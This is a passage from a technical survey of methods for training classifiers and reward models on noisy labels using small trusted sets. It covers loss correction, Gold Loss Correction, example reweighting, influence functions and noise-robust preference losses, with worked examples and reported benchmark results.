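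*Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the forward figures. The forward loss implicitly combines the model's prediction with the recorded label to estimate the true label. For the answer recorded as 0, it puts the probability of "good" at 73%, and the gradient is the difference between 0.95 and 0.73. Forward correction therefore gives less weight to a label that contradicts a confident prediction, even when the label is right and the prediction is wrong, whereas backward correction relies on many correct labels to outweigh each wrong one.

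Patrini and colleagues tested both methods with the true matrix on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They corrupted some classes by relabelling images as a similar class, such as cats as dogs. When they relabelled 60% of the images in those classes, a 32-layer network reached 53.6% accuracy without correction, 74.3% with backward correction and 87.6% with forward correction. At 20%, the figures were 89.0%, 84.4% and 89.9%, so backward correction was worse than no correction. Each of these figures comes from a single run. On film reviews with two labels, where 40% of one class and 5% of the other had flipped labels, accuracy was 58.1% without correction, 82.1% with backward correction and 80.9% with forward correction. In theory, both methods find the best classifier when data are unlimited, so Patrini and colleagues suspect that backward correction makes the loss harder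 to optimise.

More recent evidence on reward models favors the backward loss instead. In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues estimated separate error rates for each answer and then trained with either loss. On the HelpSteer ratings, training with the backward loss explained 34% of the variance in the clean labels, compared with 23% for the forward loss. The backward loss also did better on two other datasets. The team stopped training early, which may have prevented the runaway scores that make backward correction unstable. Which loss works better probably depends on how closely the model can fit individual labels.

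### Why noisy labels do not reveal their own error rates

Both corrections need μ and ν. Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates that gave the best results on held-out noisy labels, and on six small datasets they found that moderately wrong rates usually cost little accuracy. Wrong rates can still reverse a verdict. Under class-conditional noise, the share of answers that annotators approve is

approval rate = ν + (1 − μ − ν) × (share of good answers)

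The same approval rate can mean that an answer is more likely to be good or more likely to be bad, depending on the error rates. At 55% approval, 42% of the answers are good if μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, but 75% are good if μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1. Most answers are good when the approval rate is above (1 − μ + ν)/2, which is 60% in the running example.

The formula also implies that correction matters most when the two rates are unequal, because an uncorrected model then uses the wrong threshold. This helps explain the large loss of accuracy on the film reviews, where the rates were 40% and 5%. If the rates are equal, the threshold stays at 50%, and correction only restores the size of the differences between answers.

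Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* that even a developer who knows what share of the answers is truly good can find the best classifier from noisy labels alone only if there are two equally common classes. In that case the overall approval rate is (1 − μ)/2 + ν/2, which equals the threshold, so the developer can estimate the threshold from the noisy labels. But the developer cannot confirm from those labels that the classes are equally common. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that with more classes, several combinations of corruption matrix and true-label probabilities can produce the same observed labels.

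Noisy labels do set upper limits on the error rates. No kind of answer can have an approval rate below ν or above 1 − μ, so if approval rates range from 30% to 90%, ν is at most 0.3 and μ is at most 0.1. Several methods assume that the true rates equal these limits. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) give the exact condition in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*. They call it mutual irreducibility, and it requires that neither class's distribution be a mixture that contains the other's. They show that this assumption selects the explanation with the most noise among those that fit the data.

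Patrini and colleagues use a related assumption, that every class has "perfect examples" that certainly belong to it. They train a network on the noisy labels, find an input for each class that the network assigns to it with very high confidence, and use the predicted probabilities for that input as the class's row of the matrix. The estimate can fail badly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, forward correction at 60% noise reached 68.4% accuracy with the true matrix but 15.9% with the estimated one, slightly below the 17.1% reached without any correction. The assumption is also doubtful for feedback. If the best answers to a type of question get 90% approval because a tenth of them really are bad, the method will count that tenth as annotator error.

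Trusted labels remove the need for such an assumption. If 200 answers with a trusted label of 1 also have untrusted labels, and 20 of those untrusted labels are 0, the estimate of μ is 0.1. This estimate applies to the remaining data only if the trusted answers are representative of it.

### Gold Loss Correction

Simple counting requires answers that have both a trusted and an untrusted label. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) proposed Gold Loss Correction, a three-step method that can also use trusted examples with no untrusted label.

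1. Train a network on the untrusted data to predict the recorded labels, errors included.
2. Run this network on the trusted examples. For each true class, average its predicted probabilities over the trusted examples of that class. The averages form that class's row of the corruption matrix.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with forward correction on the untrusted examples and the ordinary loss on the trusted ones.

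For example, suppose three trusted answers are good, and the first network predicts that annotators would approve them with probabilities of 0.93, 0.86 and 0.91. The average is 0.90, so the estimate of μ is 0.10. Averaging the probabilities matters because if the developer counted only the network's most likely label, all three answers would count as approved and the estimate of μ would be 0. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this simpler version and found that it gave a highly biased matrix.

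The second step assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the input is known, the true label gives no further information about the recorded label. It needs this assumption because the matrix requires the probability of each recorded label given both the true label and the input, whereas the first network estimates the probability given the input alone. Hendrycks and colleagues prove that the two probabilities are equal if the input fully determines the true label. The probabilities are also equal if the labelling process had access only to the input.

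The assumption fails when annotators have relevant information that is missing from the model's input. Suppose the answers are short programs that look alike, half of them work, and the annotators ran each one before labelling it. They still reject working programs at a rate of μ = 0.1 and approve broken ones at a rate of ν = 0.3. Without the test results, the first network can predict only the overall approval rate, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, for every program. Averaging over working programs gives an estimated μ of 0.4, and averaging over broken ones gives an estimated ν of 0.6. These estimates sum to 1, so the method treats the labels as worthless even though they are fairly informative. Counting errors directly on programs with both trusted and untrusted labels would have given the right rates.

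### The experiments of 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues took datasets with correct labels, set aside a trusted share and corrupted the rest in one of three ways. Uniform corruption replaces labels with random ones. Flip corruption moves labels from each class to one other class. Hierarchical corruption, which they used only on CIFAR-100, replaces a label with one from a group of similar classes, so a bed may be relabeled as a couch but not as a beaver. They trained networks at eleven corruption strengths from 0 to 100%, plotted test error against strength and reported the area under the curve, which is roughly the average percentage error across all strengths, so lower is better.

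The table gives results with 5% trusted data, or 2,500 images for each CIFAR dataset. SST consists of film review sentences labelled positive or negative, and the Twitter task is to assign one of 25 parts of speech to each word. "Forward" is Patrini and colleagues' method, which estimates the matrix without trusted labels.

| Dataset | Corruption | Trusted data only | No correction | Forward | Gold Loss Correction |
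|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform | 39.6 | 31.9 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip | 39.6 | 53.3 | 38.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform | 82.4 | 48.8 | 47.7 | 42.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Flip | 82.4 | 62.1 | 61.6 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hierarchical | 82.4 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 34.8 |
| SST | Uniform | 45.4 | 27.5 | 26.5 | 24.2 |
| SST | Flip | 45.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 24.9 |
| Twitter | Uniform | 35.9 | 37.1 | 51.7 | 31.0 |
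| Twitter | Flip | 35.9 | 56.2 | 61.6 | 15.8 |

The gains are largest under flip corruption because the errors are systematic. If every cat is labeled "dog", the labels are all wrong but still identify the cats perfectly, and a correct matrix can translate them back. Uniform corruption at full strength destroys all the information, so no matrix can help. Trusted labels are especially valuable once more than half of a class has been mislabeled. The images that a network trained on the noisy labels most confidently classifies as dogs are then mostly cats, so the search for perfect examples tends to pick the wrong images. Under uniform corruption on CIFAR-10, estimating the matrix without trusted labels worked just as well.

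The area under the curve makes the method look more useful than it would be at ordinary noise levels. About half of each curve covers corruption above 50%, but published estimates of corruption in preference data are mostly between 20% and 40%. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Patrini and colleagues, even the true matrix improved accuracy by only 0.9 points at 20% noise. Their film-review results show that the gain can be much larger when one kind of error is far more common than the other.

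Gold Loss Correction did not always help. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested it with much smaller trusted sets on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With 1% trusted data and uniform corruption, it scored 28.1, worse than the 25.5 without correction. But with 0.1% trusted data and flip corruption, it lowered the score from 51.0 to 19.4.

On CIFAR-100 with flip corruption and 5% trusted data, giving the method the true matrix improved the result by only 0.96 points, so its estimate was good. This is somewhat surprising, since the synthetic corruption chooses each wrong label based on the true one, which violates the conditional-independence assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the method works anyway because almost every image has a single clear label.

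They also ran a test that satisfies the assumption exactly, because a weak classifier labelled the images without seeing the true labels. It was right on 40% of CIFAR-10 images and 7% of CIFAR-100 images. The improvements were smaller. On CIFAR-10, the correction reduced the error from 28.3% to 26.9% with 1% trusted data, and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 10%. A rival method, in which a network trained on the trusted data relabels the rest, reached 17.8% with 10% trusted data. One likely reason for the smaller improvements is that the weak classifier's errors depended on the image. The matrix can give the correct average error rate for cats, but it applies that rate to every cat, including those that the weak classifier always recognised.

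### Real errors

Clothing1M contains a million product images with labels collected from online shops, plus 50,000 images that people labelled by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues reached 80.67% accuracy on it with Gold Loss Correction, compared with 79.03% for forward correction under the same procedure. Both figures depend heavily on training directly on the hand-labelled images. Earlier results from Patrini and colleagues allow a rough separation of the two effects:

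| Training on Clothing1M | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Million noisy images, ordinary loss | 68.94% |
| Million noisy images, forward correction | 69.84% |
| 50,000 hand-labelled images only | 75.19% |
| Forward correction, then further training on the 50,000 | 80.38% |

Correcting the loss added 0.9 points, and further training on the trusted labels added more than ten. Patrini and colleagues did not have time to give the uncorrected network the same further training, so it is unclear how much of the final result depended on the correction. A developer with 50,000 trusted labels should at least try training on them directly before estimating a matrix.

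*Noisy Ostracods* (2024) is a dataset of tiny crustaceans in which experts corrected real labelling mistakes. The researchers used those corrections to compute the true corruption matrix, but loss correction with this matrix still performed poorly. They conclude that error rates for whole classes may be too simple to describe the mistakes. Whether someone confuses two similar species presumably depends on the particular specimen, much as whether someone misjudges an answer depends on its wording.

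### Memorising wrong labels despite a correct matrix

Researchers usually blamed such disappointing results on poor estimates of the matrix. Feng and colleagues tested that explanation by running forward correction with the exact matrix. Accuracy on new images rose early in training, then fell until it was no better than that of a network trained without correction.

The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of the answers are good, the text of an answer makes clear which half it belongs to, and each answer has one label. A model that judges every answer correctly has an average forward loss of 0.47, because it cannot predict the annotators' errors. A model that memorises the labels, treating every recorded 1 as certainly good and every 0 as certainly bad, has a loss of 0.21. The proof that forward correction finds the right model assumes unlimited data, where memorising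 is impossible. On a finite dataset, a large enough network can get a lower loss than the correct model by learning the errors.

Based on this gap, *Label Noise* (2023) proposes stopping the training loss from going below a set bound. Noisy labels imply a minimum loss that a predictor can reach without memorising them, 0.47 in the example, so a lower training loss is a sign of memorisation. Accurate error rates from a trusted set would help a developer choose the bound.

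Stopping training early also helps. Zhang and colleagues replaced 80% of CIFAR-10 labels with random wrong ones and applied forward correction with the true matrix. Accuracy was 68.4% after 200 passes through the data and 72.0% with early stopping. At 50% noise, early stopping raised accuracy from 89.1% to 90.0%. They chose the stopping point using 1,000 correctly labelled images, so a small trusted set was useful even though the error rates were already known. Their own method adds a second term to the forward loss. When the prediction and the matrix together suggest that a recorded label is wrong, this term pushes the model towards the more likely class, more strongly when the evidence is clearer. At 80% noise, with no early stopping for either method, it was 7.0 points more accurate than forward correction.

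## Reweighting, relabelling and removing suspect examples

Other methods evaluate each untrusted example separately, without a corruption matrix. They usually estimate whether training on the example helps or hurts the model's performance on the trusted set. The developer can then give a suspect example less weight, change its label or delete it. These methods don't require errors to follow a simple pattern, but the trusted set must resemble the examples being evaluated.

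### Testing each example with a trial step

The best weights for the untrusted examples would be those that produce the model with the lowest trusted-set loss. Finding them exactly would mean training a new model for every choice of weights, so Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, look only one step ahead. For each batch of untrusted examples, their method does the following:

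1. Attach a weight εᵢ to each example and take a trial step on the weighted loss. If gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss and α is the step size, the parameters move from θ to θ − αΣεᵢgᵢ.
2. Work out how the trusted loss at the new parameters depends on each εᵢ. A small move Δ changes the trusted loss by about g_T·Δ, where g_T is the average gradient on the trusted examples. Example i adds −αεᵢgᵢ to the move, so a little more weight on it changes the trusted loss at a rate of −α(g_T·gᵢ).
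3. Make each weight proportional to g_T·gᵢ, replace negative weights with zero, and rescale the rest to sum to 1.
4. Go back to θ and take the real step with these weights.

An example gets more weight when its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient on the trusted set, and no weight when it points in the opposite direction.

For example, a model with two parameters could score an answer as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ is the answer's relevance and x₂ is its length, measured relative to the average answer. The sigmoid of this score is the predicted probability that the answer is good. Both parameters start at zero, so every answer initially has a predicted probability of 50% and its gradient is (0.5 − recorded label) × (x₁, x₂).

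| Answer (all truly good) | Features | Recorded label | Gradient | Dot product with trusted gradient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | (2, 1) | 1 | (−1, −0.5) | n/a | n/a |
| Helpful | (1, 2) | 1 | (−0.5, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Mislabelled | (2, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |

With a step size of 0.1, the weighted step raises the trusted answer's score from 0 to 0.2 and lowers its loss from 0.69 to 0.60. If each untrusted answer had a weight of 0.5, their effects on the trusted answer would cancel and its loss would stay at 0.69.

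Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 correctly labelled images as the trusted set. With 40% of the other labels changed at random, accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 68.0% without correction. But random weights, which use no trusted labels, reached 86.1%. The team suspects that varying the weights acts as a strong regulariser, which makes it harder for the network to memorise errors.

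A second test gives better evidence that the trusted set helps. In this test, 40% of the labels were wrong, all changed to a single class, as happens when annotators overlook an object and label the picture "background". With only ten trusted images per class, the method reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for random weights. However, a simpler approach, stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the same 100 trusted images, reached 85.2%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where the method reached 59.3% and the simpler approach 55.2%. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

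### Learning a rule from loss to weight

Many older methods set weights from the training loss alone, but some lower the weight as the loss rises and others raise it. A high loss can mean that the label is wrong, which calls for less weight, or that the example belongs to a rare class the model hasn't learned yet, which calls for more. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses the trusted set to learn which applies. A small network with one hidden layer of 100 units takes an example's current loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The method trains this network with the same kind of trial step, adjusting it so that the trusted loss falls when the main model takes a step with the resulting weights. The weight for a given loss goes up if examples with about that loss tend to have gradients that align with the trusted gradient.

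When 40% of the labels were random, the learned rule gave less weight to examples with higher loss, but it gave them more weight when the labels were correct and the class sizes very unequal. On Clothing1M, the shop photographs with real labelling errors, the weight rose with loss at first and then fell, so the most useful images were those with moderate loss.

The table shows percentage accuracy with 1,000 trusted images. Flip noise here sends each class's wrong labels to two other classes, not one.

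| Data and noise | No correction | Fine-tuning on trusted images | Learning to Reweight | Gold Loss Correction | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 95.6 | 95.7 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 68.1 | 80.5 | 86.9 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flip | 70.8 | 74.1 | 85.7 | 88.9 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 80.0 | 80.9 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 51.1 | 52.5 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 67.7 |
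| CIFAR-100, 40% flip | 43.0 | 46.4 | 51.0 | 62.2 | 58.6 |

Gold Loss Correction did best under flip noise, where a matrix can map wrong labels back to the right ones but a weight can only reduce an example's influence. In the rows without noise, where the labels are already right, Learning to Reweight lost 7 points on CIFAR-100, presumably because it set the weights of many correct examples to zero. On Clothing1M, Shu and colleagues used 7,000 trusted images and reached 73.7%, compared with 68.9% without correction.

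The rule weights each example by its loss alone, so it gives a mislabelled common example and a correctly labelled rare one the same weight if their losses are equal. *CMW-Net* (2022) therefore also bases the weight on the class. Like the original, it assumes a trusted set with clean labels and balanced classes.

### Influence functions

Both methods look one training step ahead. An influence function estimates the effect on the finished model: how much the trusted loss would change if the developer removed one training example and trained again. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the idea from statistics. For an example z among n training examples,

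change in trusted loss after removing z ≈ (1/n) g_T · H⁻¹g_z

Here g_z is the example's gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At the end of training, the gradients of all n examples sum to zero. Removing z moves the parameters by about H⁻¹g_z/n, to a point where the remaining gradients sum to zero. The parameters move further in directions where the loss is flatter. The dot product of this move and the trusted gradient gives the change in trusted loss. If it is negative, removing the example should help, so the example is suspect. Replacing H with the identity matrix leaves the dot product that Ren and colleagues use, apart from the constant 1/n.

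The exact calculation is impossible for a large model. With 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, and inverting it is harder still. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating H⁻¹g_T, which they do once by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H. They then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. A larger trusted set adds little computation, because only its average gradient enters the formula, but the developer still needs a gradient for every training example. Methods for language models simplify the Hessian further and compress the gradients. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses one-bit projections.

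The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. Koh and Liang tested the formula by removing images of handwritten digits from the training set and retraining. The predicted and actual changes matched closely for a simple linear classifier, and their correlation was still 0.86 for a small neural network that had not finished training.

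Later tests on larger models and noisier data are less encouraging. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models, one with and one without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or related to a certain fact. They checked whether those sentences had high influence scores. The top-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but some didn't contain the construction or fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also list objections to measuring the effect of removing a single example. That effect depends heavily on randomness in retraining, and it doesn't capture what groups of examples do together. For example, if a hundred comparisons repeat the same error, removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

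Checking the scores directly takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) needed 270 trained models to validate them for a network of only 67 million parameters, and cautions that the scores may still not predict the size of the effect of retraining.

For label errors, the timing of the calculation matters too. In *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for mislabelled images in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with real human errors. The scores stopped working once the network had converged on the noisy labels, whether or not the calculation used the Hessian. They attribute this to the trusted loss, which curves so sharply around such a model that a linear estimate of the change in loss is wrong even when the predicted parameter change is right. They first tune the model on the trusted data until it reaches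 a flatter region, then use a modified formula. A developer who skips this should at least avoid scoring examples with a model that has already memorised them.

Influence scores are safest when used to decide which examples to recheck. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam-classification set of 4,147 emails and simulated a person inspecting the emails one by one. Inspecting the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than inspecting those with the highest loss first or inspecting in random order. They measured each email's influence on its own loss, so they used no trusted set. *Few Clean Instances Help Denoising Distant Supervision* (2022) uses a small clean set to compute influence for automatically labelled text, and reports that influence identifies good examples better than loss does.

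### Choosing between downweighting, flipping and deleting

A developer can't use an influence score alone to choose between deleting and flipping a suspect two-way label. Koh and Liang's formula also covers a changed label if g_z is replaced by g_z minus the gradient under the new label. For the mislabelled answer in the table, deletion removes a gradient of (1, 0), while flipping also adds its opposite, (−1, 0), which doubles the predicted benefit. With the logistic loss, whenever deletion has a predicted benefit, flipping has a larger one, so the developer needs a separate estimate of how likely the label is to be wrong.

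Whether to keep, flip or delete a suspect label depends on the probability q that it is wrong. When a reward model gives the better answer a lead of 2, a correct label widens the lead with a gradient of 0.12 and a wrong one narrows it with a gradient of 0.88. Keeping the label therefore widens the lead on average only when q is below 12%, and flipping it does so only when q is above 88%. Between those values, both narrow the lead on average, so deleting the pair is better. This fits Yeh and Li's results on PKU-SafeRLHF, where deleting the flagged pairs helped and swapping their labels did harm.

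Downweighting suits weak or provisional evidence, because the method recalculates the weights as the model improves, so an example can regain its influence. It is less suited to errors the developer has already confirmed, because it forgoes a correction that the developer could make with no extra work.

Flipping a suspect label is safer with two classes than with many because a wrong label has only one alternative. If the original label has a 90% chance of being wrong, the flipped label has a 90% chance of being right. With ten classes, the developer must also choose among the nine others. If a classifier picks the right one 60% of the time, the new label is correct in only 54% of cases, and a random choice is correct in 10%. Flipping also assumes that one of the two labels is right. If the two answers are equally good, or if people legitimately disagree about them, the flipped label is no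 better than the original.

Deletion is the right choice when no available label fits an example, a problem researchers call open-set noise. An image dataset might contain a photograph of something outside all its classes, and a preference dataset might contain a pair in which both answers respond to some other prompt. Some methods can instead delete only the label and still learn from the input as unlabelled data.

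### Finer corrections

Two recent methods replace these all-or-nothing choices with graded ones. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (VRI; Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) corrects each example with a vector instead of a single weight. A small network takes the example's features and recorded label and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each class. VRI multiplies the classifier's raw class scores by these numbers before computing the loss. As in Meta-Weight-Net, it uses the trusted set to train the small network through a trial step.

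The small network outputs a probability distribution over vectors, and the method draws one or two samples from it. A second network predicts the distribution from the features alone, and a penalty keeps the two predictions close. The penalty prevents the randomness from disappearing during training and limits how far a recorded label can shift the first prediction away from the one based on features alone.

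With 1,000 trusted images and 40% flip noise, VRI reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 65.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.5% and 58.6% for Meta-Weight-Net on the same type of network. With only 100 trusted images but a larger network, VRI reached 91.1% on CIFAR-10. To test open-set noise, Sun and colleagues treated 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 as outside the label set and flipped 40% of the remaining labels. VRI reached 64.7%, compared with 61.2% for the best earlier method and 22.3% for ordinary training.

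DivideMix outperformed VRI on CIFAR-100 with 40% flip noise, scoring 72.1% against 67.8% with a network of similar size. It treats low-loss examples as correctly labelled and the rest as unlabelled. DivideMix doesn't train on a trusted set, but Sun and colleagues point out that choosing its settings also requires clean labels.

In *TrainRef*, Ma, Liu and colleagues argue that moving an example from one class to another makes a model's confidence less reliable, especially as the number of classes grows and more examples become ambiguous. Their method instead gives a suspect example a distribution over classes, so a blurred tree might count as 60% willow and 40% oak. It uses a reference set as small as one image per class, separate from the noisy data, to select clean training examples. These clean examples shape the features used to compare examples, and similar examples then vote on the new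 label. The *TrainRef* code uses influence functions to find the errors. On three image datasets, *TrainRef* outperformed DivideMix and two newer methods.

For two-way feedback, Pan and colleagues compute a comparable soft label in *CleanRM* as (recorded label − ν)/(1 − μ − ν), where μ and ν are the error rates they estimate for each answer. With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a recorded 1 becomes 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. Neither is a probability, but over many recordings they average 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one.

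### A correct example that looks like an error

Suppose the earlier model, which judges answers by relevance and length, also receives a third untrusted answer. This answer replies to a yes-or-no question with one accurate word, and its features are (1, −3). Annotators correctly recorded it as good. Its gradient is (−0.5, 1.5), and the dot product with the trusted gradient is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Learning to Reweight gives it a weight of zero, just like the mislabelled answer, because the only trusted answer is longer than average.

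The other methods can make the same mistake. Once a model has learned to favour longer answers, the one-word answer has a high loss, and a Meta-Weight-Net trained on noisy data will give it a low weight. Influence functions can exaggerate the problem if few training answers are very short, because the loss is then flatter in the direction of length and H⁻¹ magnifies movement in that direction. With the same gradients, a curvature of 1 for relevance and 0.25 for length lowers the score from −0.25 to −2.5 (before division by n).

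If a short, correct answer with a good label is wrongly flagged as suspect, downweighting it does the least damage because the weight can be restored later in training. Deleting it loses the example for good. Flipping its label does the most damage because it teaches the model that the answer is bad.

Trusted examples of the rare type solve the problem if there are enough of them. Suppose one in twenty trusted answers has the same features as the one-word answer, and the rest are like the first trusted answer. The untrusted one-word answer still gets no weight at the start of training, when about one in ten would be just enough. Once the model has learned to rate the first trusted answer 95% likely to be good, the gradients of answers like it have shrunk to a tenth of their original size, and one in twenty is enough. Without any trusted one-word answers, the weight is still zero. A few trusted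 labels can therefore control how much a whole type of example counts, which would also help an attacker who could falsify them.

Experiments with rare classes support this. Ren and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten fours from nines when nines were up to 200 times as common. A trusted set of ten images, balanced between the two digits, kept the increase in error to about 2%. Shu and colleagues had ten trusted images per class in a version of CIFAR-100 whose smallest class had two training images. Fine-tuning directly on the trusted images reached 38.2% accuracy, slightly better than Meta-Weight-Net's 37.9%. When a class is that rare, the trusted examples may be most of the useful data about it.

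These researchers knew which classes were rare and could balance the trusted set accordingly. Rare types within a class are harder to plan for, and one reference image per class won't cover them. The gradients can help identify some of these cases. Ren and colleagues show that, within each layer of a simple network, the dot product is the similarity of the inputs multiplied by the similarity of the error signals. In the example, the mislabelled answer scores −1 because its input is similar to the trusted one (4) but its error signal has the opposite sign (−0.25). The one-word answer scores −0.25 because its error signal has the same sign (0.25) but its input is dissimilar (−1). A deep network adds up many such products, so the distinction is less clear there. A developer could still use it to separate answers that contradict the trusted set from answers that are only unlike it, and send the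 unfamiliar ones to an expert before flipping any labels or deleting any examples.

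## Whether the methods carry over to reward models

Researchers developed most of the methods above on images and short texts, where each example has its own label. Reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons. Comparisons make loss correction simpler, but annotators are more likely to make mistakes on some pairs than on others, which a single error rate cannot capture.

### One flip rate instead of two

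In a comparison, label 1 means "A is better", and the developer can call either answer A. Swapping the names reverses every label, so the error rates μ and ν also swap. If annotators err equally often regardless of the order of the answers, both rates must therefore equal a single flip rate, ρ. If they favour the answer they see first, the developer can show the answers in random order and use the average rate.

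Let p be the share of error-free choices that would go to A. The share of recorded choices that go to A is then

(1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p

and an uncorrected reward model learns this share instead of p. With ρ = 0.2, a p of 0.9 becomes 0.74. The better answer still scores higher, but its margin, the difference between the two scores, falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

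Halving every margin would have the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, so a developer could make up for it by lowering β. In fact, large margins shrink more than small ones:

| Error-free share for A | True margin | Recorded share at ρ = 0.2 | Learned margin | Part of the margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 59% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 | 29% |

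This uneven shrinking also makes the comparisons inconsistent. Suppose A truly leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, so A leads C by 4. With 20% of labels flipped, the recorded choices imply leads of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32, but the first two imply that A leads C by 1.98. No set of scores fits all three, so the learned scores depend partly on which pairs the annotators compared.

### Correcting the Bradley–Terry loss

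Let Δ be the recorded winner's score minus the recorded loser's, and let ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) be the ordinary loss. Setting μ = ν = ρ in the backward correction gives

[(1 − ρ)ℓ(Δ) − ρℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ρ)

Because ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ, this simplifies to

ℓ(Δ) − ρΔ/(1 − 2ρ)

For example, suppose the truly better answer scores 2 points higher than the other and ρ is 0.2. A correct label gives a corrected loss of −0.54 and a flipped label gives 2.79. The average, 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, is 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss on a correct label.

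*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced this loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer as β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of that answer and the starting model's. The same correction works for an ordinary reward model.

Like the backward loss for single labels, this loss has no lower bound, because the second term keeps falling as Δ grows. With ρ = 0.2, every recorded choice pushes its margin up with a gradient of at least a third, however large the margin is. Training therefore needs a way to limit the scores, such as a penalty on large scores or early stopping.

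The correction also adds variance. For a pair with margin Δ, the standard deviation of the corrected loss is Δ√(ρ(1 − ρ))/(1 − 2ρ), which is 0.67Δ at 20% noise and 2.4Δ at 40%. For a simple class of policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the learned policy's error that is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ρ) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Under this bound, matching the accuracy of clean data takes about 2.8 times as many pairs at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

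Their theory assumes that the developer knows ρ, which the developer can estimate from a trusted set. Overestimating ρ is more dangerous than underestimating it. In the example with a recorded share of 74%, assuming ρ = 0.1 gives a corrected share of (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 80% and a margin of 1.39, which is still closer to the truth than the uncorrected margin. Assuming ρ = 0.3 gives 110%, which no finite margin can match.

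Label smoothing is an older and more stable remedy, which Wang and colleagues used for reward models. It replaces the minus sign in the correction with a plus: (1 − ρ)ℓ(Δ) + ρℓ(−Δ). This limits how strongly the model fits any one label and prevents extreme scores, but it shrinks the margin a second time, from 1.05 to 0.59 in the example. Loss correction instead tries to recover the true margin.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that their corrected loss held up better than plain DPO or label smoothing when labels were flipped at random. But when Yeh and Li trained the same model on four public datasets without altering or cleaning them, the corrected loss led to lower average scores than plain DPO on all four, such as 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic's data. They were testing ways to clean data, not comparing losses, so their settings may have suited plain DPO better. Still, real annotators do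 not flip labels at random, and a method that uses one flip rate for all pairs cannot account for that.

### CleanRM: an error rate for every answer

*CleanRM* is the most direct attempt so far to use a small trusted set for this harder problem. Pan and colleagues' two-stage method uses approvals of single answers, which they consider easier to collect from users than comparisons between answers.

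1. A small network reads each untrusted answer and predicts two error rates for it, μ and ν. These turn the recorded label into an estimate of the true one, the soft label described in the previous section. The method then matches the untrusted answers to the trusted ones by optimal transport, a technique that finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Matching two answers costs more if their texts differ in meaning or if the estimated label of one differs from the trusted label of the other. Training adjusts the network to lower the total cost.
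2. A reward model learns from the untrusted answers with the backward-corrected loss, using each answer's own two rates.

Suppose 80% of the trusted answers of a given kind are good, but annotators approved only 60% of similar untrusted answers. Matching answers by meaning is supposed to reveal this gap, so that the network raises μ for answers of that kind. With μ = 0.25 and ν = 0, the estimated labels average 80%, the same as for the trusted answers.

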